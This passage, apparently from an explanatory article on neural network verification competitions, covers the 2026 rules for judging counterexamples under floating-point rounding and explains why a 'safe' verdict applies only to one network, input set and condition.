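Each sample requires only one ordinary run of the network, so the test takes much less computation than a certificate. But samples can miss the inputs where a bound fails, and loose bounds can contain every sampled value despite an error. ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026. At least two of these were probably invalid counterexamples, which a test of the bounds would not catch.

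### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, x lies in [0, 1], and the output must stay below 1.00005. The network is safe because its output never exceeds 1.

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the specified limits by up to a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 would have counted as a counterexample, even though it lies outside the box. The organisers could then have accepted both "safe" and "unsafe" as correct, because the tolerance had in effect changed the query.

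Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. The network was then run on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violated the condition exactly, the counterexample was valid and tools that had reported "safe" were penalized. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had reported "safe" were not penalized.

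Under this rule, the input 1.00005 is invalid. The input 1 is allowed, but its output falls 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that returns this input still earns ten points, as does a tool that reports "safe", but the organisers no longer treat the query as proven unsafe. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so borderline cases may give different results on another system.

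### One network, one input set, one condition

A "safe" verdict applies to one network, input set and condition, and changing any of them requires a new proof. Retraining the network or compressing its weights counts as changing the network. A proof for small changes to each pixel may not cover a rotated image, because rotation can change some pixels by far more than the proof's limit.

The value of a "safe" verdict also depends on whether the condition is the right one. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, a proof of robustness for "dog" shows that the network consistently gives the wrong answer. A proof of the first ACAS Xu property does not show that 1,500 is a suitable limit for the "clear of conflict" score or that the aircraft's sensors measure the distance correctly.
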